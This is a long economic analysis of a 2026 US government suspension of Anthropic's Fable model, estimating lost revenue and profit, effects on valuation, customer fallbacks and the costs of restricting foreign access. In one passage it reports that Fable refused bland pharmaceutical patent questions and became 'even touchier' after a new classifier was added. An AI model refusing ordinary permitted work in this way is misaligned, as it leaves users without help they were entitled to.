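Some subscribers had upgraded specifically for Fable. Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable* reported that customers who upgraded after 9 June could cancel and get back the unused part of their payment. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions said customers reportedly had to have upgraded between 9 and 14 June and cancel by 20 June, and warned that Anthropic's standard policy treats payments as non-refundable. Total refunds were probably small. The most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month, and even if a hypothetical 100,000 people had each received $100, the total would have been $10 million.

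Customers who leave permanently could cost far more. At the third-quarter rate, losing 0.3% of revenue for a year would cost about $200 million, as much as the whole suspension in the main example. Losing large accounts is the greatest danger. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, reports that customers outside the top five supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue. The top five therefore supplied 21%, an average of nearly $8 million a day each. If a customer of that average size left, Anthropic would lose $200 million in 26 days.

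There is little sign that customers left in large numbers. Ramp found that 43.5% of American businesses paid Anthropic for subscriptions or tokens in July, up 1.1 percentage points in a month, while OpenAI's share rose by 0.23 points to 39.7%. Anthropic's share reached 43.8% in August. These figures count paying businesses, not their spending, so they would miss a large customer that stayed but moved half its work elsewhere. They also exclude foreign buyers, who had more reason to worry about an American order. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* cites analysts and investors who thought political uncertainty had come to matter less than price and performance in clients' choice of model.

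FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ran its model of Anthropic's finances before the order and again six days after it. Its median forecast for annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but its forecast for the price of Anthropic's best generally available model changed. FutureSearch gave a 15% chance that the Fable tier would not durably return, which would leave Opus as the best available model, at $25 per million output tokens, and an 85% chance that the price would be $50. The probability-weighted average is about $46, so the risk of losing the premium tier lowered the expected price by roughly 7%. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October 2026, seven months before the forecast's date.

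### From lost revenue to lost profit

When sales fall at most businesses, some costs fall too. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) was about 44% in the second quarter. If the cost of serving customers fell in proportion to sales, $200 million of lost revenue would reduce profit by only $88 million.

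Anthropic could not have saved that much. According to figures in its prospectus, computing for customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic would still have paid most of this because it had reserved its servers in advance. The only large saving would have been the commission on sales through cloud marketplaces. If Anthropic makes 48% of its sales there and pays a commission of about 16%, losing $200 million of revenue saves it about $15 million and reduces its profit by about $185 million.

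The loss is therefore much larger relative to profit than to revenue. Under the 20% and 70% assumptions, the June suspension cost 1.2% of second-quarter revenue. After subtracting the saving on commissions, the loss comes to about $126 million, equal to 13% of the $974 million operating profit Anthropic reported for the quarter.

Anthropic's obligations have kept growing since then. According to Sacra, it has roughly $895 billion in computing and other commitments, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. That is $191 million a day, slightly more than the company's average daily revenue in the third quarter. About $447.5 billion falls due before 2031. The SpaceX contract, which requires 90 days' notice to end, costs about $740 million over 18 days.

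Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on flexible short-term computing rentals in the third quarter, according to Rijo, about half of its $9.9 billion spending on computing and infrastructure. These rentals cost more than multi-year contracts, so a developer that used them only to protect itself against suspensions would probably lose more in ordinary months than it saved during a suspension.

A suspension costs a developer less, however, when it is short of computing power than when it has capacity to spare. It can use the freed servers for customers of its other models who would otherwise have hit usage limits. Willison recounts that Anthropic had planned to limit subscribers' use of Fable because it was unsure it would have enough capacity.

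None of these sums would threaten a company the size of Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. A smaller developer with one successful model and the same kind of server contracts could run out of money.

### What Anthropic's filings report

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11,555m | $16,956m |
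| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating result | $974m profit | $567m loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss primarily to its short-term computing and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Nolan adds that price cuts in new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Ordinary price competition therefore cost Anthropic at least four times as much in one quarter as the suspension did, based on the estimate above.

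Nolan and Rijo do not include the suspension among the causes they report from the filing. It also happened in the second quarter, so it cannot directly explain the slowdown in the third. If the order took $137 million from second-quarter revenue, it raised measured third-quarter growth from 45% to 47% by lowering the starting point. Only lasting damage, such as lost customers or a less attractive product, could have slowed growth after June.

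Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers other reasons for the slowdown. Users disliked several versions of Opus, OpenAI's Astra model was impressive, and some people believe that customers use less AI in the summer. Mowshowitz also mentions Fable's data rules. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy that the company admitted on the night of the order "carries real costs for us with customers". It adopted the policy before the government intervened, so any sales lost to it are a cost of Anthropic's own safeguards.

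Revenue lost because of the new classifier is harder to categorise, since Anthropic built the classifier to get the order lifted. A lawyer writing for the firm Steptoe found that Fable had balked at bland patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceutical products, and that it seemed "even touchier" after its return. Any work that users moved elsewhere because of the classifier is a cost of the suspension, but no published figure separates it from work lost to cheaper models.

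Anthropic warns in its prospectus that measures like the June restrictions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its warning of possible "material revenue losses" concerns the February ban on federal use and the Pentagon's supply-chain label, not the June order.

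### The loss from a delayed release

While a new model waits for release, customers keep buying the old one. The developer loses only the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in. The size of that loss depends on how quickly rivals catch up.

Suppose that the new model would earn a premium of *P* dollars a day at its planned launch, and that the premium shrinks evenly to zero over the next *T* days. Without a delay, the developer earns *PT*/2 in total. If the launch slips by *d* days while rivals keep working, the premium has already shrunk by the time sales start, and fewer days remain. The total falls to *P*(*T* − *d*)²/2*T*, so the share lost is:

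1 − (1 − *d*/*T*)²

If the premium falls linearly to zero over 180 days, a 30-day wait costs 1 − (5/6)², or 31%, of the total premium. If the premium instead stayed constant for 180 days and then vanished, the same wait would cost 30/180, or 17%.

Fable's launch prices let us convert these shares into dollars. Its output tokens cost $25 per million more than those of Opus. If customers would buy 100 billion output tokens a day from either model (an invented figure), the premium starts at $2.5 million a day. If the premium stays constant, it is worth $450 million over 180 days, and a 30-day delay loses $75 million of that. If it shrinks, it is worth $225 million, and the delay loses $69 million. The percentage loss is higher in the second case mainly because the total premium is smaller.

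For the same reason, an early suspension is especially expensive. Fable was off sale from about its fourth day to its 22nd. If its premium shrank evenly to zero over 180 days, those 18 days accounted for about 19% of the total, compared with 1% for the last 18 days.

The premium may last less than 180 days. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the general public 30 days after Fable's launch, at $30 per million output tokens. On 24 July, 45 days after Fable's launch, Anthropic released Opus 5, which it said came close to Fable at half the price. If the premium period is only 60 days, a 30-day wait costs 75% of the premium. A 13-day wait, like the one for GPT-5.6, costs 39%, compared with 14% if the period is 180 days. OpenAI lost less than it would have from a complete delay, because about 20 companies could use the model during the wait.

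List prices are a poor guide to how fast a premium shrinks. Anthropic still charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 and first cut the price with version 5.2. But it made a concession to subscribers. It had planned to remove Fable from its subscriptions and charge by usage. Instead, from 20 July, it included the model in its Max and Team Premium plans, for up to half of each user's limit. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan unworkable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model.

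#### When rivals wait too

If the government holds rivals back as well, the premium shrinks later. Suppose that the developer waits *d* days and its rivals' progress towards customers also slips, by *r* days, with *r* no greater than *d*. The share of the premium lost is then:

1 − (1 − (*d* − *r*)/*T*)²

In the 180-day example, a developer that waits 30 days loses 31% of its revenue if rivals do not wait, 11% if they wait 20 days, and none if they also wait 30. In the last case the developer only receives its money a month later, which costs less than 1% at an interest rate of 10% a year. A developer can even gain from a regime that delays everyone if its own approval comes faster than its rivals'.

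In June the government suspended Fable and also delayed the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If the government had not acted and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day of its limited launch, Fable would have had 17 days on sale without a comparable rival from OpenAI. It actually had about 12, made up of its first days in June and the eight days before OpenAI's general release on 9 July. The suspension removed 18 days of sales but, because of the delay to GPT-5.6, only about five days of Fable's lead. The loss comes closer to the full 31% as more foreign developers, whom the government cannot delay, offer good substitutes.

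### How business customers respond

The cheapest way for a business to protect itself is to keep an older model from the same developer ready for use. This was enough for most purposes in June, since Anthropic stated on the night of the order that its other models were unaffected. This backup fails if an order covers all of the developer's models. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a catastrophic incident, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises businesses to have a redundant system that can switch immediately to another model.

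Many companies already buy AI models from more than one supplier. Sacra finds that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. The legal software company Harvey uses a mix of models. Three days after the order against Anthropic, the Pentagon announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune, though it was already in a dispute with Anthropic by then.

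Adding a second supplier costs money because the customer has to test the other model on its own work, rewrite instructions that suited the first one, and agree terms for handling data. A hypothetical firm that loses $50,000 for each day without a suitable model would lose $900,000 in an 18-day suspension. If it puts the chance of such a suspension at 10% a year, it should pay up to $90,000 a year to avoid the loss, and more if the fallback also covers ordinary technical failures.

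Open-weight models offer another kind of protection, because a customer can keep its own copy. American hosting companies offer Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on servers in the United States. But few businesses use platforms that offer such models. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI did so in August, up from 6.1% in July. Ramp links the interest in cheaper models to cost and does not mention the suspension. It has also heard from companies that make cheaper models the default for all staff. A firm that does this to save money would also lose less if the most expensive model became unavailable.

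These precautions can help or hurt the developer. A fallback to one of the developer's older models raises the substitution rate. A tested connection to a rival lowers it, but also makes it easier for the customer to return afterwards. Good fallbacks may also persuade cautious companies to use a new model in important work.

Contracts seldom deal with government suspensions. Suppliers of online software often sign service-level agreements, in which they promise a minimum level of availability and give credits if they miss it. Tech Jacks Solutions warned customers in June that no such agreement covered a government override. A customer could ask for a clause that names a replacement model and its price, reduces any minimum spend during a suspension, and lets the customer leave after a set number of days. On a minimum of $10 million a year, the reduction for an 18-day suspension would be about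 $490,000 if the whole service stopped, or about $56,000 if the suspended model accounted for 11.4% of use.

Even well-drafted contracts would protect only part of Anthropic's income. At the end of September, its customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, equal to about 75 days of third-quarter revenue. The rest of its income depends on customers choosing to keep buying.

Developers can also prepare for an order that excludes only some users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them and their customers to consider internal controls for checking users' nationality. A developer with reliable checks could have kept serving Americans in June. It would have to weigh the revenue this preserved against the cost of collecting citizenship records from millions of people and the sales lost when some refused.

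### What users lost in Italy's 2023 ban

The developer's loss does not include the harm to people who depended on the model. The best historical evidence of this harm comes from Italy, whose data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over its handling of personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers. They used hourly data on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare changes in output in Italy and other European countries. This comparison accounted for holidays or slow weeks common to all the countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Searches and network data showed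 more use of tools for getting around the block, so part of the recovery probably came from people who had regained access.

The same economists found a more complicated result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly wrote more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The later study has a larger sample and measures quality, so the 50% fall is a weak basis for estimating how much users in general lose from a suspension. Both studies concern the chatbots of early 2023, which did far less of a programmer's work than the models of 2026 do.

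*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu et al., 2023) compares the stock returns of Italian companies during the ban by their exposure to generative AI. The more exposed companies had returns about 9% lower than the less exposed ones, and the gap was wider among small and young firms. Financial analysts in Italy also issued fewer forecasts.

A month without a chatbot cannot by itself explain a fall that large. A company valued at 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.5% of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or further restrictions on AI in Italy, or other news may have affected the same companies in those weeks.

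## Foreign customers and worldwide distribution

When the June order excluded foreigners, Anthropic had to cut off Americans too. A developer usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and billing address, and can estimate a user's location from the internet connection, but it can't determine citizenship from this information. It could mistake a German engineer living in Boston for an American, or fail to recognise that a customer in Berlin is American.

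Developers know even less about the people behind a business account. A company typically buys access once and connects its own software to the model. The developer sees requests from that company's account, but not which employee or customer typed them.

The criminal penalties also made an imperfect filter risky. If a million foreigners use a model and a filter blocks 99% of them, 10,000 still have access, and each could count as a violation. Wrongly blocking an American loses the developer only a sale. A developer with 90 minutes to comply therefore has good reason to block everyone. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's prospectus similarly explains the worldwide withdrawal as a step to ensure compliance.

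### Ways to divide access

Blocking whole countries is the cheapest method, since developers already hold billing addresses and connection data. Users can get around a block with software that disguises their location, as many Italians apparently did during the 2023 ChatGPT ban. A country block also wouldn't have satisfied the June order, because the German engineer in Boston would have kept access. This method suits a government that wants to keep a model out of particular places and cares less about who uses it at home.

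Checking identity documents comes closer to what the order required, although a verified American could still lend an account to somebody else. A passport shows citizenship, but American export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, so some users would have to show immigration papers as well. Sacra reports that about 40 million smaller customers supplied 26% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, which works out at about $9.2 billion, or $230 each. If each check cost $2, an assumed price, verifying all of them would cost $80 million, less than 1% of what they spend. Anthropic could lose more from customers who refused. If those responsible for 3% of that spending left, it would lose about $275 million a year.

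Large customers would have to do most of the checking themselves. The 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 supplied the other 74% of Anthropic's revenue. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. To obey a nationality rule, Deloitte would need to know each employee's citizenship and immigration status and control which internal tools each could access.

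Access through those tools is harder to control than access through a login page. Greenberg Traurig warns that an employer's duties could extend to software agents and to any system that passes text or code to a restricted model. For example, a programming tool might automatically send a foreign contractor's work to the model for review, even though the contractor has never used the model directly. Some tools also switch to a developer's newest model automatically, so a company could start using a restricted model without deciding to. The firm advises customers to find all such connections and to record when they cut access and what they used instead. It adds that switching to an older model may need its own review, since a company may have promised its clients to handle their data in a particular way.

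A rule that excludes a few employees can affect many of their colleagues. Suppose a tenth of a company's staff are excluded foreign nationals, spread at random across teams of ten. The chance that a team has no excluded member is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If every mixed team goes back to an older model so that its members can work together, about 65% of the company's teams stop using the restricted model. The developer then loses domestic sales even if it can identify foreign nationals perfectly.

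The developer's own staff face the same problem. Mayer Brown notes that, on a broad reading of the June order, a company could need licences for foreign employees who build or maintain AI systems, wherever they work. Lutnick's second letter removed this problem for Mythos but not for Fable.

Approving whole organisations avoids most of this checking. Lutnick's list of more than 100 American institutions covered their foreign employees too, so the institutions did not have to separate them from other staff. But such a list grows slowly if officials review each organisation. At ten approvals a working day, they would need more than four years to review Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers. A foreign hospital or bank would also need a separate way to get onto the list, and officials may know little about it.

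A developer can instead sell different versions of a model to different customers, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. It could sell a more restricted version abroad and the full one at home. The extra version needs its own testing and support, and its safeguards will sometimes block legitimate work. This approach also works only if the government trusts the safeguards, which it did not do in June.

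### How much developers earn abroad

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese newswire summary of its prospectus, 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Revenue that year was $4.585 billion, so foreign customers paid about $1.5 billion.

The foreign share of use is much higher than the foreign share of revenue. Anthropic reported in 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. But many consumers pay nothing, and subscriptions supplied less than 20% of that year's revenue. Even if four-fifths of subscription revenue came from abroad, it would make up at most 16 percentage points of the 33% of revenue that was foreign. Customers who pay by usage, mostly businesses, would have supplied the rest. A foreign restriction could therefore cut off many people, while about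 half of the lost revenue would come from business accounts.

The one-third figure may be out of date. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times its revenue in the whole of 2025, and growth on that scale could have raised or lowered that figure.

OpenAI's foreign revenue is harder to estimate. The company submitted a draft registration statement in June 2026, but did so confidentially (闫, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO*). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August, about three times the population of the United States, so most of them must live abroad. But most of the revenue need not come from abroad, as Anthropic's figures show.

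### The cost of a home-only release

If a government lets a developer sell a model at home but not abroad, the suspension formula gives the loss, with *R*, daily revenue, counting only foreign sales. The table assumes that a third of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $185 million a day comes from abroad. For a single model, it also assumes a substitution rate of 70%.

| Length of restriction | One model with 11.4% of revenue | One model with 20% of revenue | All the developer's models |
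|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $63m | $111m | $1.9bn |
| 3 months | $190m | $333m | $5.6bn |
| 6 months | $380m | $666m | $11.1bn |

If the foreign share were 25%, every figure would be a quarter lower. At 40%, they would all be a fifth higher.

These figures apply to a model that foreign customers were already using or would have adopted quickly. If foreign customers have only had the old model, the developer loses just the premium that the new one would have earned abroad. If the premium shrinks evenly to zero over 180 days, a three-month wait eliminates 75% of the foreign part, or 25% of the worldwide total. In the earlier example, with a total premium of $225 million, the loss is about $56 million.

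The June suspension cost Anthropic an estimated $137 million in sales. By the same arithmetic, it would have lost about $46 million if it could have shut out only customers abroad. The $91 million difference is slightly more than the $80 million that identity checks on its smaller customers might cost, so a developer that expected several such orders would have a financial reason to build the checks in advance. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the checks, because the revenue figures are based on where customers are, not the nationality of their staff. Even with the checks, an order like June's would have removed some sales to American companies with foreign employees.

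### Why foreign buyers may want a discount

A foreign customer has to consider that the American government could cut it off while its American competitors keep access. Let *h* be the yearly probability of this happening and *L* the customer's loss when it does. The customer should prefer another supplier if:

*h* × *L* > yearly advantage of the American model, after its price

A hypothetical European bank pays $1 million a year for an American model. If a cut-off would last 90 days and cost the bank $10,000 a day, *L* is $900,000. With a 10% yearly chance of a cut-off, the expected loss is $90,000 a year. The American model must therefore be worth at least $90,000 a year more to the bank than the alternative, or the supplier must cut its price by 9%.

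The bank could keep a tested replacement ready, which is cheaper than leaving. If this cuts its daily loss to $2,000, the expected loss falls to $18,000 a year. By this calculation, the bank is better off keeping the American model and paying for a backup, as long as the model is clearly better.

A foreign government may care less about its average losses than about when it loses access. The United States is most likely to cut off an ally's access during a dispute between them, which may be when the ally most needs the model. So a defence ministry could reasonably pay more for a weaker model that it controls.

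Other suppliers also carry political risks. China's government could restrict a hosted Chinese model just as the United States restricted Fable. An open-weight model is safer in this respect, since nobody can recall a copy, but its developer may not publish the next version.

Many buyers would also struggle to run the largest open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16-bit precision it takes up about 5.6 terabytes, so running it requires many linked processors. Most customers would rent those processors from a hosting company. Some hosts, such as Fireworks, are American, so a buyer that left Anthropic for Kimi K3 would still be subject to American orders if it used one of them rather than a host elsewhere.

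The best Chinese open-weight models are still some months behind the best American ones, which gives foreign buyers a reason to keep using American models. But their choice depends on the best American model they are allowed to use. If American developers are six months ahead and the government keeps each new model at home for three months, the lead abroad shrinks to three months. A six-month restriction would eliminate it. Short restrictions therefore leave most of the American advantage intact, but long ones can create the foreign competition that critics of the restrictions predict.

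### Have foreign buyers switched?

Much of the talk about switching in 2026 was prediction. Four days after the order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum said that foreign customers might drift towards models made in their own countries (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). He thought China had such models but that Europe had "no real answer". After OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6, the risk-intelligence company RANE argued that the American restrictions threatened to give Chinese rivals a victory in foreign sales. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows that a customer has moved its spending.

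The evidence that companies build on Chinese models is firmer, but it points to motives other than fear of an American government order. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sacra attributes the appeal to cost and control over how a model behaves. American firms are also the wrong group for testing whether foreign customers fear such an order.

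Spellbook, a Canadian maker of legal software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product for lawyers. A customer worried about US government orders would have gained little from that move, because the government had restricted both suppliers in June.

The Pentagon's experience suggests how quickly a large government customer can leave. It says that by mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, a few months after the two fell out over military use. But it had been told to stop using them, and it could switch to other American models. A European ministry that wanted to avoid American suppliers altogether would have fewer good choices.

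Anthropic's sales after July suggest a limit on how much foreign business it could have lost. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. If a third of second-quarter revenue came from abroad, foreign sales were about $3.9 billion. If they had then fallen by half, domestic sales would have had to rise by 95% in three months to produce the third-quarter total, which seems unlikely. If foreign sales had instead stopped growing, domestic sales would have had to rise by 70%, which is more plausible given that total revenue had grown by 144% in the previous quarter.

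Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much as they had then. That makes mass departures unlikely, but the figure combines all countries, so growth could be slower in some of them.

The evidence therefore counts against a large and immediate loss of foreign customers, but it is much less useful for judging slower changes. A government that decided in June to develop or buy a domestic alternative might not spend much on it until 2027, and a company under contract might not switch until the contract expires. Foreign customers could also have added a second supplier while continuing to spend more with Anthropic.

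### What happens to cloud companies and other resellers

Many foreign customers buy American models through a cloud company, so a restriction on the developer also affects the reseller. The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through Amazon and Google rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙. In 2025 these sales came to about $2.16 billion, of which the two companies kept about $351 million.

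A software company may buy access to a model from Amazon, build it into a product and sell that product to a consulting firm, which lets its own clients use it. A nationality rule has to work at every step, but a company in the middle may have no direct contact with the final user. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to confirm that none of their suppliers is still sending requests to a suspended model through another platform.

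The scope of the legal duty is uncertain. Mayer Brown warns that if the government can treat remote access to a model as an export, it could apply the same reasoning to any company that offers AI products over the cloud. Sellers of tools that find software flaws would be especially exposed. On a narrower reading, the government was concerned only with the two models' ability to support attacks, and most resellers would face little risk.

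A cloud company loses its commission on Anthropic's sales during a suspension, but it can make up much of that if customers choose another developer's model on the same platform. Anthropic also has to keep paying for its servers. It owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue and no plan to sell* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon and Google have more to lose as shareholders than as sellers. In one quarter of the first half of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its investment in Anthropic than it earned from advertising.

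Resale can also delay payment to the developer. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a dispute or delay in collection could hurt its cash flow even where it has a direct contract with the customer. Bills for a model that stopped working mid-month are an obvious source of such disputes.

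### Different rules, different products

A developer that sells worldwide has to satisfy several governments. The European Union has its own powers to have a model withdrawn, and China requires developers to file public-facing models with the authorities. According to Zhou's summary in *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that American and Chinese rules could move further apart. Washington might stop AI companies from serving customers with links to China, and Beijing might respond by limiting access to American models and applications. Anthropic also warns that strict rules in the West could help competitors in less regulated countries grow faster.

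When the rules differ only in strictness, a developer can sell one product that meets the strictest. Anthropic did something like this in July with Fable's new classifier, so programmers in Japan and Texas got the same extra false alarms. This keeps engineering simple, but every customer has to put up with the drawbacks of one government's demands.

Some rules may conflict directly. An American order might require an employer to exclude staff by nationality in a country whose employment law forbids this. The employer could then obey both only by withdrawing the model from everyone there. In other cases, the developer could make a separate version for each market, with its own safeguards and list of permitted users.

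Whether a separate version is worthwhile depends mostly on the developer's size. If one costs $15 million a quarter to test and support, Anthropic could easily afford it for a market that supplies 1% of its revenue, since such a market was worth about $170 million in the third quarter. A developer with quarterly revenue of $100 million would earn $1 million from a market of the same relative size and would do better to leave. Multinational customers also have to test their software on both the American and European versions, because an instruction that works on the first may fail on the second.

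## How the risk of suspension enters a company's value

The June suspension cost Anthropic an estimated $137 million in sales, which is very little for a company that investors had valued at $965 billion a month earlier. But investors value a company on what they expect it to earn over decades, and a government that has suspended a product once may do so again, perhaps permanently.

### Short outages and permanent losses

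To value a company, investors add up the cash they expect it to generate in every future year, counting distant cash for less than early cash. If the cash flow grows at a steady rate, the sum has a simple form:

value = *C*/(*r* − *g*)

Here *C* is next year's cash flow, *r* is the yearly return that investors require and *g* is the yearly growth rate. A company that will generate $10 billion next year, with *r* at 10% and *g* at 5%, is worth $200 billion.

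A temporary suspension removes part of one year's cash flow and does not affect later years. If suspensions occur *λ* times a year on average, and each costs a fraction *k* of that year's cash flow, the expected annual cash flow falls from *C* to *C*(1 − *λk*). The company's value falls by the same fraction, *λk*.

Suppose an 18-day outage happens every second year (*λ* = 0.5) and removes 6% of revenue while it lasts. The 6% figure matches the earlier example of a 20% revenue share and a 70% substitution rate. If cash flow falls in proportion to revenue, *k* is 0.06 × 18/365, or about 0.3%, and the company loses about 0.15% of its value.

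A permanent loss has a different effect. Let *h* be the yearly probability that the company loses its cash flow for good. The chance that the cash flow has survived shrinks by about *h* each year, so the expected cash flow grows at roughly *g* − *h* instead of *g*:

value = *C*/(*r* − *g* + *h*)

With *r* − *g* at 5% and *h* at 0.5%, the denominator rises from 5% to 5.5% and the value falls by about 9%. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, the loss is $136 billion, compared with $2.2 billion for the outages.

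This comparison is slightly uneven because the permanent loss is a hundred times rarer than the outages, and the outages affect only 6% of revenue. The table therefore includes some cases in between. If a fraction *m* of the cash flow is at risk of permanent loss, the company's value falls by *m* × *h*/(*r* − *g* + *h*).

| Restriction | How often | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| 18-day loss of 6% of revenue | Every second year | 0.15% |
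| One-year loss of all revenue | 0.5% chance a year | 0.5% |
| Permanent loss of 6% of revenue | 0.5% chance a year | 0.55% |
| Permanent loss of a third of revenue, such as foreign sales | 0.5% chance a year | 3% |
| Permanent loss of all revenue | 0.5% chance a year | 9% |

Lasting restrictions therefore matter far more than short outages. With 6% of revenue at stake in both cases, a permanent loss expected once in 200 years costs shareholders almost four times as much as an 18-day outage every second year. In June, Roytburg reported, the analyst David Linthicum predicted that Anthropic and the government would reconcile within 48 hours and fall out again in six weeks. If they fell out every six weeks and each dispute caused an 18-day outage, the company would still lose only 2.6% of its value.

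The 0.15% figure is too low for a developer with thin margins, because most of its costs continue during an outage. If cash flow is 15% of revenue and the developer saves only 7.5 cents for each dollar of lost sales, the same outages cost about 0.9% of its value. The permanent loss depends more on *r* − *g*. A 0.5% hazard reduces value by 5% when the gap is 10%, and by 14% when it is 3%. A fast-growing company is especially exposed because most of its value comes from cash flow in distant years, which a permanent restriction would eliminate. If it generates no cash for the first five years, the 9% loss becomes 11%.

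The hazard *h* has the same effect on value as adding half a percentage point to *r*. An analyst who lowers the expected cash flow to allow for suspensions and also demands a higher return because of them counts the risk twice. The higher return is justified only if suspensions tend to happen when investors' other holdings are doing badly, for example because a government restricts several developers at once.

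Nobody has a good estimate of *h*. The June order is a single case and lasted 18 days, so it provides some evidence about temporary suspensions and very little about permanent ones.

### How markets reacted in June

Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in June 2026. The closest substitute was a perpetual future on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, which let traders bet on the price at which Anthropic's shares would eventually trade. The contract had no expiry date, and traders settled it in cash without owning a share. On the morning after the order, CoinDesk's *Anthropic's pre-IPO shares fall* (2026) reported that the contract had dropped 3.7%, to about $1,627.

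A 3.7% fall from a valuation of $965 billion would be about $36 billion, or some 260 times the sales that Anthropic probably lost. Traders could justify such a fall if they raised their estimate of *h* from zero to about 0.2% a year, or if they saw an 11% chance that Anthropic would soon permanently lose a third of its cash flow.

However, the contract is too thinly traded to support much interpretation. Its open interest, the value of all outstanding bets, was about $8.6 million, less than a hundred-thousandth of the company's valuation, so a few traders could have moved the price. CoinDesk also links the order to the contract's decline from highs above $1,800 after Fable's launch. But the 3.7% drop to $1,627 must have started from about $1,690, so most of that decline came earlier.

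The contract was at new lows on 23 June, after more than a week of talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. crypto.news' *Anthropic futures shrug off Coinbase debut and hit fresh lows* attributes some of the traders' caution to a lack of information about the coming share sale. Anthropic had not said how many shares it would sell, which made it hard to convert a company valuation into a share price. The exchange Coinbase warned that the eventual price could be 25% above or below the contract's, a difference almost seven times as large as the fall after the order.

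For comparison, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's valuation in prediction markets fell by about 4% in October on news of its third-quarter revenue. The slow quarter, which traders had partly expected, moved prices about as much as the suspension of the company's best model.

#### Partners

Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and resell its models, so a serious threat to the company should have hurt their shares. The order came on a Friday evening, and the market next opened on Monday 15 June. Amazon rose 3.16% that day, according to Briefing.com's *Market advances on oil retreat, mega-cap leadership* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite rose 3.1%, because President Trump had announced a peace agreement with Iran on Sunday and oil prices had fallen. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was up 3.0% at midday, when the Nasdaq 100 was up 2.9%, according to a market report on Webull.

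Both companies' shares therefore moved with the market, but this doesn't show that the order was harmless. If a stake in Anthropic made up 5% of a partner's market value (an assumed figure), a 3.7% fall in the stake's value would lower the partner's share price by less than 0.2%. Ordinary news moves these shares far more. A week later, Alphabet fell 5.2% in a day after another leading AI researcher left for a rival, and Amazon fell 4.4%, according to Trading Economics' *US Stocks Close Mixed Pressured by Megacaps* (2026).

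Smaller shareholders are better indicators. An analyst quoted in Herald Business' *SK Telecom reappraised as AI play from defensive telecom stock* said that the stake's value relative to the holder's own market value is what matters. While SpaceX was preparing to list, shares in two South Korean financial firms with relatively large stakes in it rose by as much as 568% and 298%, whereas Alphabet's rose by at most 25%. Shares in SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that owns part of Anthropic, have at times risen by more than 10% as investors revalued its stake.

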